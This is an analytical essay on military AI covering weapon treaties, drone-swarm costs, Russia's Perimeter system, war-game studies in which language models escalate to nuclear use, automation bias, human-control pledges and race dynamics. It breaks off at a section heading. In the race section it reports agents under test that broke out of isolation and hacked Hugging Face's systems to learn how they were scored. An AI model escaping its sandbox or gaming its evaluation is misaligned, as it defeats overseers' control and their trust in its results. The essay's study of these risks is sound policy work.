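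By then mines were killing or injuring thousands of civilians a year, often long after the fighting had ended. Campaigners could point to the victims, and retired generals said that armies could manage without the weapon. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Even so, its members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and the United States has hardly used the weapon since 1991.

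Diplomats warned in 2021 that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be of little use if the countries making them stayed out, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). The landmine treaty is evidence that this is too pessimistic, since it changed the behaviour of some countries that never joined. But it also shows that restraint can weaken when a country feels threatened. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and laid mines there on a huge scale, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided they might need mines themselves, and all five left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

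Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than mines or blinding lasers. They have no single distinctive part that a treaty could prohibit, as a blinding laser has, and an inspector who examined a drone could not know what software it would run the next day. They are also much more useful to armies than either of those weapons was. Jamming is so common in Ukraine that drones that need no radio link have a large advantage, and an army that gave them up would be at an immediate disadvantage. The Red Cross's narrower proposal, a ban on weapons that target people, is closest to the laser precedent, but compliance would still be difficult to verify.

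### Could swarms kill a tenth of humanity?

At the 2017 talks, campaigners showed a film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. The serious argument behind the film is that autonomy removes a limit on killing, because a million piloted drones need many pilots, but one person might be able to launch a million autonomous ones.

Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke concluded in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that swarms of autonomous weapons were worrying but unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. They argued that armies could not make enough of these weapons, and that at the expected cost swarms could not compete with existing weapons of mass destruction. They saw considerably more danger in the use of AI in and around nuclear forces.

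Ukraine's government says the country made a few thousand drones in 2022 and about two million in 2024. For 2025, it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones for about $2.6 billion, or roughly $580 each.

A rough calculation from these figures assumes, generously, that one drone in ten kills somebody. Killing 100,000 people, about as many as died at Hiroshima, would then take a million drones. They would cost $580 million and use up less than three months of Ukraine's planned purchases. Killing 800 million people, the threshold for a global catastrophe, would take 8 billion drones and cost about $4.6 trillion, well over a year of world military spending. Ukraine would need nearly 1,800 years to buy that many at its planned rate.

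| | 100,000 deaths | 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Drones needed | 1 million | 8 billion |
| Cost | $580 million | $4.6 trillion |
| Time at 4.5 million a year | Under 3 months | About 1,800 years |

Cost is a weaker limit than it was, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed success rate. If every drone killed someone, the cost of killing 800 million people would fall to about $460 billion, which a large country could afford. Production could also expand, since factories already make more than a billion smartphones a year.

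Delivery is the greater obstacle. Most of these drones fly 10 to 20 kilometres, so an attacker would have to bring them close to people all over the world, while the survivors took shelter and put up nets and jammers. A single missile can carry several nuclear warheads to another continent in half an hour. Maas and colleagues' conclusion about global catastrophe still holds, although a swarm that killed as many people as a small nuclear weapon is much easier to imagine than it was in 2023.

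Drones could do more damage indirectly, by threatening nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks deep inside Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number nearer 20, with about ten destroyed. Pilots flew the drones remotely, and Ukraine said software could take over if the signal failed. Some of the bombers belonged to Russia's nuclear force. Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on military sites that would disrupt its ability to retaliate. Russia did not use them, and it still had its submarines and land-based missiles.

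## AI and automation in nuclear decisions, 1985–2026

Maas and colleagues saw more danger in using AI around nuclear forces than in drone swarms. Governments began automating parts of nuclear command long before modern AI. In the 1970s Soviet engineers started work on Perimeter, a system that would pass on an order to launch nuclear missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

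Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, it works as follows:

1. In a crisis, the general staff switches the system on by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the general staff.
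3. If the sensors register both, the system forms a launch order and transmits it to special rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads.
4. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order. Missiles that receive it launch without any action by their crews.

The Soviet Union tested its Dead Hand system on 13 November 1984. A rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them. The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge* says the system went on duty in 1983, but other accounts give January 1985, which fits better with a test in late 1984.

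Accounts also conflict on what the system left to people. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. RAND describes a system that can launch without oversight or live commands from national leaders. But Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, told the journalist David Hoffman that Soviet leaders had rejected a fully automatic version, and that officers in a deep bunker would make the final choice. All three accounts are compatible with a crew in a bunker, but they differ on whether the crew was meant to use judgement or follow a procedure. Even officers who were free to refuse would have had little information to base a decision on, because they would have lost contact with Moscow and their instruments would have been showing nuclear explosions.

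Perimeter's makers thought it would make a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received a warning of attack had only minutes to act before he might be killed. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait, knowing that the order to retaliate would go out even if he died. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and nothing would launch.

This argument is good but incomplete. Perimeter protected the launch order but not the missiles, so a leader who expected to lose most of his silos still had a reason to launch early. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter an American attack on Moscow.

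RAND lists three ways the United States and Russia could inadvertently enter a nuclear war: a false alarm from early-warning sensors, the escalation of a conventional war near Russia's borders, and a false signal in Perimeter. A single event could make both of Perimeter's checks give a false result, as it could with satellites and radars. For example, a terrorist's nuclear bomb in Moscow would set off the explosion sensors and might also cut the lines to the general staff. The bomb would have to explode while the system was switched on, which presumably means during a crisis.

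According to Blair, the United States dealt with the same problem by giving some commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This policy lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. It kept human judgement in the decision but gave more people the power to start a nuclear war.

Perimeter remained after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to it in an online quarrel with President Trump. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

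### The first experiments with language models

Perimeter follows fixed rules. A large language model learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to write replies to questions. It could summarise intelligence, predict what an enemy will do or draft options for a president. Researchers have tested how such models behave in imaginary crises.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They put a language model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from negotiations to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. They tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three opening situations.

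All five models escalated at first, and all built up their armed forces even when the game began without a conflict. In those games GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulated fortnight, or 0.2 per cent of the nearly 600 actions the eight countries took in a typical run. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear attacks about 7 per cent of the time, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

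Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised the American president in an imaginary crisis near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models simulated teams of the same kind. The teams could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. The number of actions that each model chose about as often as the experts did was 16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

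GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let an AI weapon choose targets, but all three models were also more inclined to hold fire unless someone fired on them. A clearer weakness was that the results barely changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as "aggressive" sociopaths. A model that cannot represent such differences cannot reliably predict what a particular foreign leader will do.

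### Twenty-one simulated crises

Newer models used simulated nuclear weapons far more often in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

The models chose from an "escalation ladder" of 30 steps, adapted from one that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne scored the steps from −95, for complete surrender, to 1,000, for full strategic nuclear war. Steps that involved using tactical nuclear weapons started at 450, and threats of a strategic attack started at 850. Payne gave the models descriptions of the steps but not the scores.

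Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an action and secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one and told only the side whose move it had changed.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games between AI models, and at least one threatened a strategic attack in 16. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear moves. Eight of the steps available to the models were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

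| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full strategic war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7 per cent is a single case.

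Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one appearance out of six and lost every game against another model. When the game had to end by a stated turn, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. In one of these games, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, just after Gemini predicted a conventional attack. The deadlines came with different stories, such as a regime fighting to survive, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

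Full strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule produced the other two. A forum post mocked the press coverage with the title *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. The accidents could take GPT-5.2 to full war only because it was already close, having chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and the large nuclear campaign in the other.

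### What such games can show

The most substantial criticism came from Panda and Reddie (2026), two specialists in war games. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, they argued that war games exist to study how people think under pressure, so games between models show something about models but very little about nuclear crises. The escalation did not surprise them, because models learn from written sources, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials mostly voice their doubts in private, where models cannot learn from them.

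Payne had already accepted part of this. He wrote that simulations would be useful only if researchers checked them against what is known of human reasoning, and that nobody was proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests, more hopefully, that AI could help leaders see where escalation tends to get out of control. Panda and Reddie are right that Payne's results cannot predict how presidents would behave. The results still matter if a staff officer asks a model for advice, because the model's tendencies then affect the options, whether or not those tendencies resemble a person's.

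It is much less clear what those habits are, because small changes in a prompt's wording have large effects. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the peaceful scenario from Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral 7B. Telling the model to write down ways to calm the situation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature. But if a few dozen words can reduce escalation, others can presumably increase it, and a real crisis would supply plenty of deadlines and threats.

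The language in which a model writes its analysis can change whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country whose opponent could not retaliate, telling them that this was an academic game and that the country's leaders expected to win. When the country was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to the English question to write out the analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese instead produced a rate of 37 per cent.

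The largest test so far had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about a crisis or war, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, though the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. The researchers asked every model each of these questions five times. All five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and 24 per cent of cases included both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

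GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a rival | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, but the game ends at a stated turn | 100% of appearances |
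| Touchent, in English | One move against a helpless opponent | 100% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because a model has more chances to use nuclear weapons in a longer game. With a 2 per cent chance on each turn, it would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. Most of the rest probably comes from the instructions. Payne told some models that their opportunity might never return, and this appeared among their stated reasons for attacking. Touchent made launching the surest way to win, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation without setting up a contest.

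None of these figures reliably estimates what a model would advise in a real crisis. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since Payne's games, and those models may behave better or worse. A model can look restrained in one test and reckless in the next, which is the most useful finding for anyone thinking of using one.

### Do people overrule the machine?

Governments say that a person will always make the decision. The protection this gives depends on how often people reject bad advice from a machine. Psychologists call the tendency to accept machines' advice too readily automation bias.

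In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer that alerted them to problems and was usually right. When the computer failed to flag a problem that the instruments plainly showed, these students missed it 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the computer. When the computer recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, about two-thirds of the students who had it followed the recommendation.

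In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The participants then received advice from a person or an AI and could change their answer. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short training course could make officers worse at the job before further training made them better. But the participants were members of the public answering an online survey, and trained officers with lives at stake may behave differently.

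In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait misidentified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The trained crew fired, as their procedures allowed, and killed both airmen.

A very accurate warning system can mislead people more easily than a poor one. Suppose a system classifies 100,000 events, only one of which is a real attack, and is right 99.9 per cent of the time. It will almost certainly detect the attack, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms, so any one alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. An officer who has seen the system be right thousands of times may find that hard to believe.

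The American officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had raw sensor data to compare with the display. A language model that summarises the data removes some of that protection, because the summary may read smoothly and leave out details that do not fit. An officer who has time to read only the summary cannot check it independently.

The options a decision-maker is given matter as much as the facts. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to the models' list of answers. On arms control, the models had previously had to choose between co-operating and refusing. With the new option, they rejected both in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed co-operating on certain conditions. Similarly, when a president has seven minutes to choose from a list of three options, the person or system that wrote the list has already made part of the decision.

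### How armed forces use language models

The public record shows that militaries use language models widely, but not that they use them in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues cite a report that in July 2023 the US Defense Department was testing five language models for military planning. Two years later the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025 it opened a website that offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff.

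Operational use is harder to document. In *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a blog timeline drawn from press reports, skyresearch says that American forces used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks during the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, but does not establish what the model did. Most of the concerns in this section would apply if Claude helped choose targets, but few would if it only translated documents.

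The raid added to a dispute that had begun the month before. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, reportedly gave the company until that Friday to lift its restrictions (Tech Newsday, *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*). Anthropic did not lift them, and Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

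An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight. But Anthropic knew more about how Claude could fail, and no law specifically barred the uses it was worried about. Neither of its two refusals concerned nuclear launch, and according to the blog, it had already agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help leaders decide faster and better but must never decide for them. Missile warning, where errors have been most frequent, is also the most likely place for AI to enter nuclear command, because the work requires sorting large amounts of data in very little time.

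### Promises of human control

Governments have begun to set limits on automation in nuclear decisions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

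The first promise covers the information that reaches a president, which might include a machine's summary of the warning data. The second covers only the decision, so a government could keep that promise while automating everything that leads up to the decision.

By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries had said in some form that people would stay in control. Israel and North Korea have made no such promise. Russia is one of the seven, although it has Perimeter. If Yarynich was right about the officers in the bunker, Russia can claim that a person makes the decision even with Perimeter.

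Legislation has been weaker than its sponsors wanted. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to prohibit federal funding for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system, but Congress did not pass it. Instead, the defence act of December 2024 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring a deliberate human act to carry out a president's nuclear order. A later Congress could easily change this statement of policy, which barely addresses the advice the president receives.

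In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. More than 100 countries voted for it, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. Both had already endorsed human control in some form, so their opposition suggests that they did not want other countries to have a say in how they run their nuclear forces.

No treaty limits automation in nuclear command, about 41 years after the Soviet Perimeter system entered service in 1985, and that lag is still growing. Governments have responded unusually quickly to language models, promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons before any country was known to have put a language model in the chain of command for a launch.

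Promises of human control are very hard to verify because that control depends on procedures inside the most secret part of a country's armed forces, and on software that, as with drones, a government could change after an inspection. Seeing an officer press a button doesn't show whether the officer weighed the evidence or approved whatever appeared on the screen. Testing the model would not settle the matter either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

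Governments may also see an advantage in giving up control. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that an automated system can make a nuclear threat more believable, because people have less power to call it off.

In 1993 Blair proposed taking all nuclear forces off alert and storing the warheads away from the missiles. Officers would then have hours or days to question a machine's advice, and inspectors could check that the warheads were in storage far more easily than they could check software. The usual objection is that in a crisis each side would rush to put its warheads back on its missiles, fearing that the other would finish first.

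## Competition over the most advanced AI, 2023–2026

The main argument for building more powerful AI as quickly as possible is also that a rival might finish first. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, have competed to build the most capable general-purpose models. Several are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at nearly all mental work. Some expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

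### Is this an arms race?

American officials often talk as if the development of advanced AI were a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. The government has also tried to slow China down by restricting sales of advanced chips. On 16 November 2026 it tightened the limits again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

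Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres. That is more than any country except the United States spends on its armed forces. But most of this money is commercial investment, not a military response to a rival. Google would still have to keep up with OpenAI even if every Chinese laboratory closed.

It is also doubtful that China is racing to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find little sign of it in China's public statements or actions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that US-associated actors had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of such a race. American policy has been inconsistent too, since the government lets Nvidia sell its second-tier H200 chip to China under licence. Scott Bessent,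 the US treasury secretary, says China has ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own. China could be preparing for a race, or it could just want not to depend on American suppliers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a country is racing if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before others. They did not think anyone was doing this yet. The competition is also not an arms race in the stricter military sense, although militaries use the same models and China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions. It could become one if enough officials on both sides believed it already was.

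### Losing the race, starting a war, losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to build the most advanced AI risks losing the race, provoking a war, or building a system that nobody can control.

The danger of war comes largely from uncertainty. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they cannot measure a rival's AI with much confidence, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. One side might also have planted hidden flaws in the other's military networks. If a government thought its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage, it might attack while it still could. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which adds to the tension over China's claim to the island.

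Rendall and colleagues are unsure that such fears would lead to an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government fighting a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

The risk of losing control of AI has no close parallel in earlier arms races. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the same behaviour can result from many goals, and a system may find an unintended way to earn the reward. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent testing organisation, found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test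 was scored.

That is good evidence that current systems can break rules on a large scale in pursuit of a score, but much weaker evidence that a future system would permanently take power from humanity. Experts disagree widely about whether one would. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

The case for racing often takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who criticise this argument, set out a version in which each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

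The answer changes if racing could destroy both countries. Suppose a country racing alone has a chance *p* of causing a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 3 if *p* is above 25 per cent. The game then becomes Jervis's stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do so. The numbers are illustrative, but much of the argument about racing depends on how large each government thinks the risk is.

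### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has an ability level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress is *c* − *s*, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets a payoff of 0.

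If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its rival can overtake it only by going below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the rival stays behind. If the leader chose 0.7, the rival could win with a safety level just below 0.4, which is worth more than the 0.35 it would get by losing. The leader therefore stops at 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

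In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

The model partly supports an argument made in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could give up some of it for safety. A larger lead makes the leader safer if nothing else changes, but the steps that widen a lead can also raise enmity. If chip controls increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 40 to 50 per cent. Rendall and colleagues add that a lead helps only if the country uses it for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration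 would.

More surprisingly, information can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) each have an ability drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own ability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know both abilities, the average lead is a third and the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent, because a team that is only just ahead drops nearly all its precautions. With five teams, the average gap between the top two shrinks to a sixth and the risk reaches 83 per cent.

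In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed and openness in the competition. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when nobody knows what a rival has, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the pace is already making companies cut corners. They may both be right, since Kreps is mostly concerned with war by miscalculation, while Brundage is also concerned with accidents.

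The teams in the model choose once, cannot negotiate, and compete for a single prize. Real companies can talk to each other, and their customers may prefer a reliable product. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, in which case slowing development would slow some of their research.

### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that if companies keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely". AI systems would do more and more of the research, including research on better AI. Human deliberation and political procedures would not speed up nearly as much.

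Imagining the Cold War at ten times its actual speed illustrates the difficulty. The 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to 31 hours. If institutions kept to their old pace, almost a century of technical change would take place in the nearly ten years between the first usable hydrogen bombs and the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the Kreps and Brundage volume, doubts that ideas turn into weapons that fast. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. If he is right, slow organisations would delay the weapons as well as the treaties. His argument is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. AI might also help institutions keep up, for example by monitoring compliance with agreements.

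### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival states might restrain each other without a treaty. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, they wrote, others would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

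Mutual sabotage resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but a saboteur has to act before a rival's project succeeds, without knowing how close it is. Nothing clearly marks the point at which ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. The target can spread its computers over many sites and keep copies of its models, so a cyberattack might only delay it. Bombing would do more damage, but the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and an attack on either could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think mutual sabotage probably won't work.

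The strategy also depends on what China expects to happen if only the United States builds superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China expects to be almost completely disempowered, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. If Chinese leaders did not expect this, they would have little reason to risk a war over a data centre, which would weaken the deterrent but also make a preventive attack less likely.

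Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned that officials who feared defeat more than disaster might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI, and called this "global Russian roulette".

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Much of the fear of losing the AI race assumes that the winner could dominate everyone else, but Fearon argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains very dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI is. North Korea, for example, is fairly safe from invasion despite its tiny economy. AI would change this only if it enabled a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat both.

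Submarines are his best example. An attacker would have to destroy every one at sea at about the same time, along with the bombers and land-based missiles, and nobody could rehearse the operation. If it required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. AI could improve the steps, but without realistic tests a leader could not know by how much.

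The argument is weaker for a small force such as Britain's, which normally keeps one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker might have to find only that one. Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Missile submarines could not reach Baikal or Qinghai from the sea, so a navy would have to build them there, and Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep.

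Mobile missiles can hide among decoys. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 identical-looking decoys, and an enemy fires 300 warheads, each of which destroys a different target. On average, the attack destroys 30 launchers. If the enemy's AI can tell the launchers from the decoys, the same number of warheads could destroy all 100. Edward Geist, whose work Fearon cites, argues that combining data from many sensors may be too hard for any computer because the necessary information is missing. That is plausible when the defender keeps inventing new tricks, but much less certain for decoys that an enemy has watched for years.

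Fearon's case is strongest on missile defence, because nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. A country facing a perfect shield could deliver them by underwater drone or smuggle them into its enemy's cities in advance. This might preserve deterrence, but a bomb hidden in a foreign port is easier to steal or set off by mistake than one in a guarded silo. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous.

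They could also be slow. The Avangard glider, which Russia presented as an answer to American missile defence, entered service 17 years after the United States left the ABM Treaty. If a rival's AI improved greatly within months, a country would have to rely mostly on the forces it already had.

Others think superintelligence might produce a weapon that no countermeasure could stop. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers one that could overcome cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems, giving its owner an advantage like that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. Fearon objects that no policy can protect against a weapon if people are free to imagine it having any power. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable.

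Fearon has the stronger argument on whether a leader could confidently plan a first strike against a large, well-protected force. As he recognises, his argument is less conclusive about what frightened leaders might do in a crisis. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, since threats of retaliation may not stop people who are hard to identify or willing to die.

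### Measured in doublings

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the cyber tasks these models can complete by how long a human expert would need. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. In 2026 it revised the doubling time to about 4.7 months, and the newest models then exceeded that trend.

The table compares this with political steps, assuming that task length doubles every 4.7 months.

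| Step | Time taken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a training pause after the July attack | 5 weeks | 1.2 times |
| Companies sign the White House accord after the July attack | 11 weeks | 1.5 times |
| Geneva group's extra time to draft rules on autonomous weapons | 2 years | 34 times |
| Ban on blinding lasers, from adoption to entry into force | 33 months | 130 times |

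The fastest steps were voluntary. The trend toward models that can do longer tasks may not last for years, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Even so, a treaty that named particular abilities could be out of date before it took effect.

### The pauses and the accord of 2026

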